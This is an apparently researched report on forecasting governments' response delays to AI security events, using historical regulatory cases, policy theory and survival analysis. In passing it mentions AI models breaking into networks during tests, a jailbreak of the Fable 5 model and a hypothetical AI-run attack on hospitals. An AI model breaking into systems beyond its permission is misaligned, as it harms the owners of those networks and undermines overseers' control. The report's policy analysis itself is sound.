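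The delay is partly due to the scale of the proposed rule, which would cover about 316,000 organisations in sixteen sectors. Many commenters wanted it to cover less and to fit better with other agencies' rules. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security caused further delay. The Congressional Research Service also cites the Trump administration's orders to reduce the regulatory burden.

Scale can't be the whole explanation, because TSA's permanent rule for pipelines, railways and buses is also late and would cover only about 293 operators. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* proposed the rule in November 2024, 42 months after the attack, and TSA had not finished it by June 2026. Meanwhile, TSA has kept renewing its emergency directives, which has kept pipelines under binding rules but may also have made the permanent rule less urgent.

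The Coast Guard, which belongs to the same department, did finish its rule for ports and ships. The rule took effect in July 2025, but operators have until July 2027, more than six years after the attack, to submit their security plans. It built on a 2002 law and applies only to firms that already had to file security plans. An agency has less to argue about when it extends an existing system than when it creates a new duty for 316,000 organisations.

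### What carries over to AI security events

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how soon Congress would make AI developers report security incidents after an AI-run attack shut several hospitals for a week. The forecaster might compare the cases like this:

| Case | Statute in question? | Harm the public could see? | Could officials already compel firms? | Remedy drafted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes |
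| *Exxon Valdez* | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Colonial Pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes, for pipelines | Partly |
| Equifax | Yes, none passed | Hardly | Partly | Yes |
| Salt Typhoon | Yes, none passed | No | Disputed | No |
| 737 MAX grounding | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

The grounding is not a useful comparison here because it was not done by statute. The first three cases are the closest because the hospital attack has visible victims and several states have already passed reporting laws that Congress could copy. They suggest that a statute, if Congress passes one, would take eight to seventeen months to be signed. *Deepwater Horizon* shows that Congress may not pass one. If the attackers only copied patient records, Equifax and Salt Typhoon would be closer matches, and the starting estimate would be no statute for years.

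The AI security events of 2026 have mostly resembled that second version. Mythos exposed flaws in software, and the break-ins during tests caused little damage that anyone outside the companies noticed. It is therefore a mistake to forecast the reaction to them from disasters that killed children or covered beaches in oil. Of the three cyber cases, only the one that left drivers without petrol quickly led to a binding federal law. Three cases are too few to prove that the shortage was the reason, but it is sensible to assume so by default.

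Past emergency actions on other technologies are a good guide to how quickly governments can act on AI, but a poor guide to what happens next. The export directive against Fable 5 came three days after the model's release, as quickly as the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX. But the FAA had undisputed authority and long practice in deciding when an aircraft is safe, and it kept the plane grounded for twenty months while Boeing changed the software. The Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, before its legal theory had been tested. A closer legal match is the 1937 seizure of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine that was seized as misbranded because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and it had none.

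Recall also works differently for some AI models. Inspectors could collect bottles, and airlines could park aircraft. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in a day because it ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and copies stay in use after the developer withdraws it. Groundings and recalls are therefore the wrong reference class for open-weight models, however quickly the order is given.

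Asilomar resembles Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos because in both cases the people who understood the danger held back first. The biologists' restraint turned into official guidelines because NIH paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. Frontier AI is instead funded by private investors and customers. Government contracts give officials some of the same leverage, but a company can do without a contract more easily than most university biologists could do without a grant.

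The delay from statute to rule is the part of this comparison most likely to apply to AI, because rules under any federal AI law that leaves the details to an agency would go through the same consultation, White House review and lawsuits. The delay would also do more harm with AI. Ransomware has changed little enough since 2022 that a late reporting rule will still be useful, whereas an AI rule based on a technical threshold could be obsolete before it took effect. Legislators can avoid the delay by putting the duties in the statute itself, as California did with SB 53, which took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

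Nearly all of these cases are American, which limits their use as comparisons for the European Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission's enforcement of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, matches those investigations in both jurisdiction and type of action. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine in December 2025.

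## Why most events bring little change and a few bring it quickly

In the older cases, Congress passed five statutes within two years of the events that prompted them. Three other events have led to no comparable statute, even though one of them happened more than fifteen years ago. Political scientists have several explanations for this pattern, and these affect how a forecaster should divide the probability between a quick response, a late one and none at all.

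### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, calls an event a "potential" focusing event if it is rare, does harm or suggests that harm could follow, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Nobody can tell how much attention such an event will attract until afterwards. Birkland looks for its effects over the following two years.

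The AI events of 2026 meet these conditions only partly. Anthropic knew what Mythos could do before anyone outside the company did, and it chose when to announce the model. Officials heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak before the public did. An AI-run attack that closed several hospitals would meet them much better, because nobody could plan the announcement and the victims would be obvious.

Even a clear focusing event does not guarantee change. People who want change present the event as a policy failure, and people who prefer the existing rules try to delay any change. Birkland found that oil companies' representatives appeared before Congress less often after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and that they talked about oil spills in general when they did appear. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, by contrast, did no visible damage, so the nuclear industry came forward willingly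 and argued that its backup systems had worked. An AI company that catches its own model breaking into someone's network can similarly argue that its safeguards worked.

Events also prompt people to propose more remedies than a legislature can enact. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few measures it had the power to pass. Similarly, Mythos led one White House official to suggest licensing, but the administration ended up with voluntary tests.

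Birkland's account therefore predicts action when the harm is clear and someone can propose a feasible remedy. It predicts little action when the harm is open to dispute, when opponents can wait for attention to fade, or when similar events have become routine.

### A problem, a remedy and willing politicians

In 1984 John Kingdon proposed a broader explanation, drawing on interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. In his "multiple streams" account, problems, remedies and politics develop largely independently. Specialists refine proposals whether or not anyone is worried about the problem, and elections change who holds power for unrelated reasons. A major change becomes likely when people recognise a problem, a workable remedy exists and politicians are willing to adopt it, all at the same time. Kingdon called this a policy window. Someone still has to use the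 window, and it is usually an advocate who has been promoting the remedy for years.

Zohlnhöfer, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Change*, explains that a policy window can open after a change of government, public opinion or the party system, as well as after a disaster. But Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone can use them. Attention can shift quickly, while specialists are slow to develop proposals and make them acceptable. Cairney (2017) concludes that successful advocates have a solution ready.

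Applied to a legislature, Kingdon's account gives these expectations:

| Problem recognised? | Remedy drafted? | Politicians willing? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A statute, possibly within months |
| Yes | No | Yes | Emergency measures or an inquiry; a statute later, if at all |
| Yes | Yes | No | Bills and hearings, then a wait for political change |
| No | Yes | Yes | Nothing until an event or new data draws attention |

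The USA Patriot Act shows how fast the first combination can work. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Birkland writes that many, if not most, of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began more than a year after them and reported in 2004, so Congress legislated without its findings. A forecaster can estimate what a fast AI statute would contain by reading existing bills, because a new event will probably have little influence on the text.

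A weakness of Kingdon's account for forecasting is that, once a law has passed, anyone can say that the three conditions must have been met. Cairney complains that most scholars apply the account superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. A forecaster can avoid judging in hindsight by writing down beforehand what would count as meeting each condition. "Politicians willing", for example, might mean public support from the leaders of both chambers.

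### Friction at each step

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked in 1993 why most policies barely change even though problems, proposals and politicians come and go. Their answer, as summarised in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), is that a settled group often controls both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it, and policy stays the same until that control breaks down. Baumgartner and Jones called the resulting pattern of long calm and sudden change "punctuated equilibrium".

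*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) added an explanation based on friction, meaning the difficulty of getting people to agree. Scheduling a hearing takes less agreement than passing a bill through one chamber, which takes less than enacting a law. The paper's main example is Social Security, the American public pension system. Between 1939 and 1950, two presidents urged expansion, committees held hearings, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, but Congress made only two minor adjustments. In 1950 it raised benefits by 77% and greatly extended coverage.

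They write the basic idea as an equation:

*R* = *βS* − *C*

Let *S* be the strength of the signal from outside, *β* the benefit of acting on it and *C* the effort of deciding. The response, *R*, is zero until *βS* exceeds *C*. Suppose *β* is 1 and three events have strengths of 2, 5 and 4. If a hearing takes 1 unit of effort, an executive order 3 and a statute 10, legislators hold hearings after all three events, the president issues orders after the second and third, and Congress passes no statute.

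To test the idea, Jones and colleagues assembled fifteen sets of American data with 305,486 observations, including newspaper stories, hearings, executive orders, statutes, budgets, elections and share prices. They sorted the policy data into 19 topics and calculated the yearly percentage change in each topic's total. A fall from 24 health hearings to 12, for example, is a change of −50%. They checked whether most changes were tiny and a few were enormous.

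One of their measures was kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and increases with extreme values. They also fitted an exponential curve to the large increases in each series. A slope closer to zero means that very large increases are more common.

| Yearly change in | Kurtosis | Slope for increases |
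|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 | −0.885 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | −0.647 |
| House hearings | 29.3 | −0.575 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | −0.507 |
| Statutes | 23.8 | −0.448 |
| Congressional budget authority | 85.3 | Another curve fits better |

The slopes follow the predicted order, from newspapers, which can change topic easily, to statutes, which need both chambers and the president. Kurtosis does not follow that order, since it is higher for hearings than for statutes and lower for executive orders than for newspaper stories. Jones and colleagues prefer the slopes because a few extreme values can distort kurtosis.

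Small numbers may also explain part of the order, because chance alone produces bigger percentage swings in small totals. The average topic had about 37 newspaper stories a year but only about 18 statutes and three or four executive orders. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that among exponential curves, more large changes come with less stability, so only the budget data clearly combine unusual stability with unusually many large changes.

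The general pattern has some support elsewhere. Baumgartner et al. (2009) found that in each country they studied, yearly changes had higher kurtosis (more very small and very large changes) where decisions were harder to make. But these studies measure the size of yearly changes and don't link them to events. They make a long wait followed by a burst more plausible, but they don't show how long the wait will be.

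### Mass shootings and state gun laws

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) comes closer to measuring responses to events. It matches 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from the fifty US states between 1990 and 2014 with 169 mass shootings. In each shooting, the attacker killed at least four people, including at least three who were not relatives or partners. The study excludes gang and drug violence.

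They compared how each affected state changed after a shooting with how the other states changed over the same period. This supports a causal reading if the timing of shootings is close to random, and they found little reason to doubt that. Of the 32 economic, demographic and policy variables they checked, only unemployment was associated with more shootings.

| In the year after a mass shooting | Change | Statistically significant? |
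|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | +15% | Yes |
| Firearm laws enacted | +9% | No |
| Laws enacted by Republican legislatures | +32% | Yes |
| Laws enacted by Democratic legislatures | +7% | No |
| Laws loosening gun restrictions, Republican legislatures | +115% | Yes |
| Laws tightening gun restrictions | No clear change | No |

In an average state, the 15% increase amounts to about 2.4 extra bills. States enacted an average of about 2.6 firearm laws a year each, so a 9% increase would be roughly a quarter of a law, or about one extra law for every ten extra bills. The data are also consistent with no extra laws.

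Attention seems to be part of the reason for the extra bills. Luca and colleagues found that an extra hour of gun coverage on the evening news was associated with 13% more bills. Legislators also respond far more to visible harm in one place than to the same harm spread out. Luca and colleagues estimated that one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as about 125 ordinary gun homicides, although this figure is imprecise.

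More surprisingly, Republican legislatures passed about twice as many laws loosening gun control after a massacre. They had a majority and organised supporters, and they already believed the remedy was more armed citizens. Kingdon's account would predict this result, while friction alone would not.

The results on whether laws tightened or loosened gun rules are less certain than the count of bills. Two people classified each law from a summary and agreed only 52% of the time, so Luca and colleagues used just the 37% of laws that both classified the same way, as tightening or as loosening. Shootings with ten or more deaths seemed to lead to stricter laws under both parties, but this is based on only eleven cases.

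### Bills and hearings are not responses

A new bill or hearing belongs under "official attention" in the chain of dates. Counting it as a response would make institutions look much faster than they are. In the gun data, new bills appeared promptly nearly everywhere, but almost no stricter laws followed.

Bills still have some value as evidence. In a paper in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson expect government activity to reflect public priorities more strongly where friction is low. Hearings face little friction, so more hearings on AI would suggest that concern has reached Congress, but they would be little evidence of whether Congress can agree on anything. A bill that gains a full text and sponsors from both parties is better evidence than ten new bills that repeat one another.

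Forecasters also need to specify what a law would do. Congress could react to an AI security event by requiring outside tests of models, by funding AI for cyber defence or by overriding state safety laws. All three would count as "a federal AI statute", but the last could leave developers with fewer duties than before.

### The shape of a delay forecast

The evidence suggests that an event has a sizeable chance of bringing no response, and that the responses that do occur cluster early, with a few coming late. Many forecasters would naturally give an average delay with some uncertainty on either side, which doesn't capture this pattern. Suppose 100 similar events had the following results, which are invented for illustration.

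| Period after the event | Events followed by a statute | Yearly chance if none has passed yet |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 25 | About 13% |
| Years three to ten | 15 | About 3% |
| None within ten years | 60 | |

If the early statutes take a year on average and the late ones six, the average delay among the 40 statutes is nearly three years. But only about two of the 100 events lead to a statute in the third year. A forecast of "about three years" would fit almost none of the events, and it would leave out the most likely result, which is no statute.

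The table also shows that a forecast should change as time passes, because the yearly chance of a statute drops from about 13% to about 3% after two years without one. When the chance falls this way, a long wait so far is a reason to expect a longer wait ahead, though people often call such a law overdue and expect it soon.

How often events bring a response, and how quickly, depends on the type of response. Company actions and orders under existing powers will probably come mostly in the first days or weeks after an event, while statutes will probably follow a smaller share of events.

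The chance of a statute can also jump on a known date, without any new event, because legislatures work to a calendar. Luca and colleagues point out that legislators usually can't act until the next session, and some state legislatures do not meet every year. Bills in the US Congress lapse when its two-year term ends, so the FRONTIER Act must pass before 3 January 2027 or be reintroduced.

An election can greatly change the chance of an AI law. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a majority that wants a law and has a 50% chance of passing one, and a 60% chance of a majority that has a 5% chance of passing one. The overall chance is 23%, but after the vote it will be either 50% or 5%, so it is better to record both cases and update when the result is known. The same method works for a drafted text, since a ready bill makes a response in the first two years more likely, and a late response or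 none less likely.

### Does pressure build up?

The opposite view is that even events without a response add to the pressure on legislators until they act. In the earlier example, events of strength 2, 5 and 4 each fell short of the 10 needed for a statute. If their strengths add up, the total reaches 11 after the third event, and Congress acts.

Jones and colleagues compare policy to an earthquake, in which friction holds the plates in place while pressure grows. Kingdon also thought that events close together reinforce one another. A second crash soon after the first may make people see a trend instead of bad luck. In his interviews with transport specialists, aviation accidents came up only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago within months of each other.

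Repetition can also weaken an event's impact. Birkland suggests that frequent events may stop focusing attention, and that opponents of change can rely on memories fading. Looking at famous laws doesn't show which effect is stronger, because almost any statute follows a string of earlier incidents.

Preparation, rather than alarm, may build up from one event to the next. Each failed campaign leaves behind draft bills, allies and experienced advocates. Christopher Poliquin, who co-wrote the shootings study, told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects supporters of gun control to be better informed and readier with specific policies each time the issue makes news. The next law would then become more likely even if public attention returned to its old level after every event.

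To separate these explanations, researchers would need a list of events chosen by the harm they did, including those that drew no response. For each event they would record the number of similar events in the previous two years, the news coverage, the party in power and whether a full bill already existed. If pressure accumulates, a statute should become more likely as the number of earlier events without a response rises, other factors held constant; if people grow numb, it should become less likely. If the effect of earlier events disappears once researchers account for drafted bills, preparation is the better explanation.

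The years after a statute passes would also help distinguish friction from imitation. If the statute released built-up pressure, another law in the same legislature should be less likely for a while, whereas imitation should make similar laws elsewhere more likely. Jones and colleagues could not separate the two in their data. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect of shootings on bills in neighbouring states, which counts against one kind of spillover, but the similar AI laws in California, New York and Illinois look a lot like imitation.

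The AI events from April to October 2026 can't show whether accumulated pressure leads to legislation, because they all fell within one Congress. A federal statute in 2027 could be explained by accumulated pressure, by a change in Congress after the November elections or by bills that already existed. State legislatures would be a better test, since there are fifty of them with different majorities and calendars. For now, forecasters have more reason to raise their estimate when a bill gains a majority than when another event passes without a response.

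## Estimating the delay, including events that brought no response

An estimate of the response delay has to include both events with a dated response and censored cases, which have had no response so far. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the methods these researchers use, called survival analysis. The same methods work for laws and orders, with a response in place of a death or a relapse.

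### The survival curve

Let *T* be the time in months from public disclosure to the response. The survival function, *S*(*t*), is the probability that *T* is longer than *t*, which here is the share of events still without a response after *t* months. The probability of a response by then is *F*(*t*) = 1 − *S*(*t*). The hazard is the rate at which responses arrive among events that have not yet had one. If 50 events have had no response at the start of a month and two get one during it, the hazard is about 4% a month.

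Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to estimate *S*(*t*) in 1958. The estimate starts at 1 and drops only when a response comes. At each of those dates, the forecaster counts the events still waiting just before it, *n*, and the responses that arrive, *d*:

new *S* = old *S* × (1 − *d*/*n*)

A censored case counts towards *n* until its observation ends, and not after that. Here is the calculation for ten invented events, six of which brought a response:

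| Month | What happens | Waiting just before (*n*) | Multiply by | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Response | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Response | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Observation of one event ends | 8 | | 0.80 |
| 8 | Response | 7 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 11 | Response | 6 | 5/6 | 0.57 |
| 12 | Observation of one event ends | 5 | | 0.57 |
| 17 | Response | 4 | 3/4 | 0.43 |
| 22 | Response | 3 | 2/3 | 0.29 |
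| 24 | Observation of two events ends | 2 | | 0.29 |

The median delay, the time at which *S* first falls to one half or lower, is 17 months. If the forecaster drops the four censored cases, the median of the other six is only 9.5 months.

The opposite mistake is to assume that every censored case never got a response. This raises the estimated share of events without a response after two years from 29% to 40%, because it ignores the possibility that the events watched for only six and twelve months got a response later.

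Nobody can calculate a mean delay from these data, because some of the delays have not ended. Clark and colleagues write that medical researchers seldom use the mean, because a few very long survival times distort it.

With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for *S* at 17 months runs from about 0.1 to just over 0.7, so the true share still without a response could be a small minority or a large majority. The far end of the curve is usually the least reliable part because so few cases remain.

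The method also assumes that when observation of a case ends is unrelated to when a response would come. That holds if observation of every case ends today. It fails if a researcher stops following events once news coverage fades, because those events are probably the least likely to bring a law. The method further assumes that early and late cases have similar delays, which is doubtful when one happened in 1937 and another in 2024.

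### Never, or not yet?

Ordinary survival methods treat every event as one that will get a response eventually. For statutes this is plainly wrong, so it is better to split the forecast into the chance of any response, *p*, and the delay if one comes. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the medical version, in which some patients are cured and never relapse:

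*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *S*ᵤ(*t*)

The first term, 1 − *p*, is the share of events that never bring a response, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the survival function of the others. As time passes, *S*ᵤ(*t*) falls to zero, so the whole curve flattens at 1 − *p*.

Estimating *p* is difficult before the curve has flattened. In one invented world, 40% of events bring a response, after 24 months on average. In another, every event does, after 70 months on average. Both have a constant hazard among the events that will get a response.

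| Months since disclosure | Responses per 100 events if 40% ever get one | Responses per 100 events if all do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 12 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 | 25 | 29 |
| 60 | 37 | 58 |
| 120 | 40 | 82 |

After a year the two worlds look identical. After two years they differ by four responses in 100, which is less than one response in a sample of twenty events. Yet the forecasts differ widely. An event that has gone two years without a response has about a 20% chance of ever getting one in the first world and a 100% chance in the second.

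Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show the same thing with real patients in a leukaemia trial. With more than seven years of data, the curve levels off, so a cured group is plausible. When they cut the same data to one year, the curve is still dropping at the end.

They also describe a check that divides the estimated *S*ᵤ at the end of observation by the estimated *S*. A result below 0.05 suggests that the researchers have watched long enough. In the first invented world, the ratio is 0.72 after a year and doesn't fall below 0.05 for about seven years. By 5 December 2026, the Mythos announcement was eight months old. Forecasters therefore can't use the 2026 events to estimate what share of AI security events will never lead to a statute, and have to rely on older cases or judgement.

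### Estimates by instrument

The eight older events used earlier to compare statutes are enough to estimate a survival curve. Congress acted on five of them, after 8, 10, 10, 17 and 22 months. Three still have no statute: Salt Typhoon after about 23 months, Equifax after 99 and *Deepwater Horizon* after 188. *S*, the estimated share of events still without a statute, falls to 0.88 at 8 months, 0.63 at 10, 0.50 at 17 and 0.38 at 22. The median delay is therefore between 17 and 22 months, and 62% of events have a statute within two years.

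Two more of the older cases belong on this curve. Congress reformed aircraft certification 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash, and it never passed the general law on recombinant DNA that it debated in the 1970s. Adding them gives 60% within two years and a median between 21 and 22 months, so the result doesn't depend much on them.

The chance that an event leads to a statute depends heavily on the kind of harm. Of the seven events whose harm the public could easily see, six led to a statute within two years. None of the other three (Equifax, Salt Typhoon and recombinant DNA) did. The real difference is probably smaller, because famous cases were more likely to make the list. If there is one forgotten disaster without a statute for each of the seven visible ones, the rate drops from 86% to 43%. If there are two, it drops to 29%. The mass shootings study, which did not select its cases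 by fame, also suggests a low rate. An estimate of 30% to 60% seems defensible for a visible disaster, and well under a third for a security event without visible victims.

Company actions are much faster. The dated ones from 2026 took 0, 1, 14, 62 and 71 days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes an older case, in which Uber suspended tests of its self-driving cars within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The paper contrasts self-driving cars, which identifiable companies control, with deepfakes, which anonymous users can make and spread. The same problem slows the patching of open-source software. A short delay is therefore a fair forecast only when one company controls the product.

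Emergency orders followed two of the five AI events used as starting dates. One was the export directive on Fable 5. The other was Italy's ban on ChatGPT. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* reports that Italy's data protection authority imposed the ban under existing privacy law about 120 days after ChatGPT's launch. The older emergency orders, on pipelines and the 737 MAX, took one to 20 days.

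Executive orders came 56 days after Mythos and 334 days after ChatGPT. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that another came on 29 September 2026. If the break-ins during tests prompted that order, the delay was 61 days, counted from when Anthropic first disclosed them.

Agency rules are the slowest. The Coast Guard's cyber rule took effect 50 months after the Colonial Pipeline attack, CISA's was unfinished after 66 months and TSA's after 61. These are three outcomes of a single attack, so they are weaker evidence than three independent cases. An agency rule under a new statute also requires Congress to pass the statute and the agency to then issue the rule. If Congress passes a statute 30% to 60% of the time, and 63% of statutory orders to write a rule lead to one, as at the Interior Department, the chance of a rule is roughly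 20% to 40%.

| Instrument | Chance of a response | Delay if it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Company action on a product the company controls | Well over half | 0 to 10 weeks |
| Emergency order under an existing power | 10% to 40% | 1 day to 4 months |
| US executive order | 20% to 60% within a year | 2 to 11 months |
| US federal statute after a visible disaster | 30% to 60% within two years | 8 to 22 months |
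| US federal statute after a security event without visible victims | Well under a third within two years | No completed case |
| US agency rule under a new statute | 20% to 40% | 4 to 6 years or more |
| First fine under a law already in force | Too few cases | About 2 years from the opening of proceedings |

These ranges are rough judgements from a handful of cases, not confidence intervals. The last row rests only on the European Commission's case against X. Other governments can make rules much faster than the American government. China's binding rules for generative AI took effect 258 days after the release of ChatGPT. None of the cases involves a treaty, so estimating the delay for one requires a separate reference class.

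Most of the biases make institutions look faster than they are. The executive order and emergency order rows use events that are well known in the field, and minor events seldom bring an order. The 2026 data can also include only short delays, because nobody has tracked those events for a full year.

A bigger list of incidents helps only partly, because an incident is more likely to enter a database if the press covered it, and press coverage probably makes a response more likely too. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) draws on the AI Incident Database, which had 1,365 records, and treats it as a sample of publicly visible failures rather than a census.

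### Correcting official deadlines

If a government has set itself a deadline, forecasters can use that too, though such deadlines are usually optimistic. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to forecast their own projects by thinking through the steps of the plan and neglecting how long similar projects took. They recommended starting from the record of similar projects.

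Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind, divides each actual result by the original estimate, and raises the new estimate by an amount, called an uplift, that would have covered a chosen share of past overruns. In 2004 guidance for the British transport department, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

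Those uplifts are for the cost of railways and don't transfer to AI rules, but the procedure does. Here it is with seven official deadlines from the cases already described:

| Task | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 24 months | 24 months | 1.0 |
| White House framework for testing models | 60 days | 60 days, according to an official | 1.0 |
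| CISA rule on reporting cyber incidents | 43 months | At least 56 months | At least 1.3 |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | 30 days | 42 days | 1.4 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | 24 months | At least 40 months | At least 1.7 |
| Cyber defence directives for US agencies | 30 days | At least 57 days | At least 1.9 |
| Coast Guard standards for tank leak devices | 1 year | At least 10 years | At least 10 |

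The EU amended the law to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another.

Four of the seven ratios are minimums, so they are censored, and the Kaplan–Meier method handles them as it does censored delays in months. *S* falls to 0.71 at a ratio of 1.0 and to 0.54 at 1.4, the highest ratio for a completed case. The median uplift is therefore above 40%, but these data are not enough to estimate how far above, or to estimate the uplift for an 80% chance.

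For a twelve-month deadline, an uplift of 40% gives about 17 months. Adding the average lateness that Gersen and O'Connell found for American agencies gives about 25 months. A forecaster could reasonably use 17 to 25 months as the central range and keep some probability for no rule at all. For example, *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* describes a 2024 White House framework on screening orders for synthetic DNA that set a deadline for new proposals, but the deadline passed without any.

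The seven tasks are a convenience sample, and the tank leak rule was chosen because it is notorious. The ratios also give a twelve-day delay on a one-month task as much weight as a five-month delay on a one-year task. A proper reference class would include every deadline in a set of statutes or orders and separate the short deadlines from the long ones.

### Published figures that don't support a forecast

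Most published lag figures are worse than a rough calculation from dated cases. Failure-First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* reports a median of 2,032 days, or more than five and a half years, from the first documentation of an AI failure to a regulator's ability to enforce a rule against it. The project listed 90 events, but the median covers only the nine that had reached enforcement. Including the other 81 as censored cases could not lower the median and might make it impossible to estimate.

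The nine also have little in common. The shortest delay, 65 days, ended in a recall of Waymo's driverless cars after a near miss with a school bus. The longest, 3,008 days, ended in a new anti-bias law after software that predicts reoffending showed racial bias. The median delay doesn't describe either case.

Later figures from the same project are no more reliable. A version with 133 entries lists prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads) as the only failure with a fully computable lag. Failure-First puts that lag at 1,421 days, but counts to an enforcement date that had not yet arrived. Its longest "completed" lag, 3,362 days, ends with a non-binding document from NIST, the US standards institute. Failure-First stated its limits more openly in an early version, which said that data on ten events could not support statistical conclusions.

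The underlying index has a formula, which Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, sets out. It adds the time from documentation to a voluntary framework, from framework to enactment, and from enactment to enforcement:

(*T*framework − *T*doc) + (*T*enact − *T*framework) + (*T*enforce − *T*enact) = *T*enforce − *T*doc

The middle dates cancel out, so the total alone doesn't show whether the delay came from drafting or enforcement. Wedd also lists the stages separately, and that list is more useful than the index.

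The comparisons with other industries mix different kinds of regulatory action. Wedd compares the 737 MAX grounding, about 4.5 months after the first crash, with more than 40 months without an enforced law that specifically requires protection against prompt injection. The grounding was an emergency order under an existing power, whereas such a law would be a new technical mandate. If emergency orders were compared with each other, the AI figure would be three days, for Fable 5. Failure-First also lists "typical" response times, such as 12 to 36 months in aviation, without naming the cases behind them. The aviation figure is the time taken to certify a new type of aircraft, which is not a response to a failure.

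*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* tracks six AI milestones in the United States, the EU, Britain and China. It marks cases without a binding rule by the end of 2025 as censored and reports that the American and British median delays had not been reached, which is the right way to present delays that are still open. Its other medians are less reliable. It gives China's as 10.2 months in one place and 31 in another, depending on how it groups the milestones, and the EU's lower bound as 32 months and then as 62. It also warns that the delays for later milestones look short partly because one law, the AI Act, covered several earlier milestones at once.

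Even this careful effort treats an announcement as a law in one place. It dates the "finalized" AI Act to 373 days after ChatGPT's release, but that is when political agreement was reached in December 2023, nearly eight months before the Act entered into force.

The same mistake is easy to make with the June 2026 executive order. Recording its voluntary scheme as a rule gives a delay of 56 days, but the delay to a binding federal duty to submit models for testing has not yet ended.

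### Which indicators are worth collecting?

Estimating the delay more accurately requires better records, and Liu proposes indicators to track. Reporting latency is the time it takes for a development to become reliably visible to the authorities. Institutional response time is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Coverage is the share of deployments that the reports include. Liu writes about embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), and mostly about its effects on work, but the indicators also apply to security events.

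Liu defines a substantive response more strictly than most. The delay ends when an institution imposes an enforceable duty, provides money or other material support, or opens a formal review, but not when it makes a public statement or holds a preliminary consultation. Counting the opening of a review is too generous for a forecast about binding rules. If the European Commission opens its planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, the delay will end that day under this definition, perhaps years before any fine. Recording the instrument and the step it reached solves this problem.

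Reporting latency would improve on the public record by capturing gaps such as the two months before anyone reported the false police tip. However, officials can shorten institutional response time, which is counted from verification, by taking longer to verify the signal. The two measures should therefore appear side by side, with the dates of the incident, the report and the verification.

Coverage is the hardest to measure, since nobody has a list of the incidents that companies did not report. Outside auditors could estimate it by searching a random sample of a company's internal logs and counting how many of the incidents they find had reached a regulator. Without such an estimate, a fast response time may only mean that officials deal quickly with the few cases they hear about.

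Liu also suggests automatic triggers for a review. In a warehouse, for example, a review might start when robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu calls these thresholds illustrative and not empirically validated, so they are not evidence of when governments will act. But if a government adopted such a trigger, the review's start date would no longer depend on when officials noticed the change.

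None of these indicators measures whether a response worked. Failure-First's early version includes a final stage that requires evidence that a rule reduced the failure it targeted, and concludes that almost no AI governance has reached it. Incident counts alone can't provide that evidence, because a new reporting duty will raise the number of recorded incidents in its first years even if AI systems are becoming safer.

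## Combining the delay with a capability forecast

A survival curve gives the chance of a response within a certain number of months of an event. Planners usually want the chance of a response by a calendar date, such as the end of 2028, which also depends on when the capability and the event arrive. The response date is the sum of three parts:

*R* = *C* + *G* + *T*

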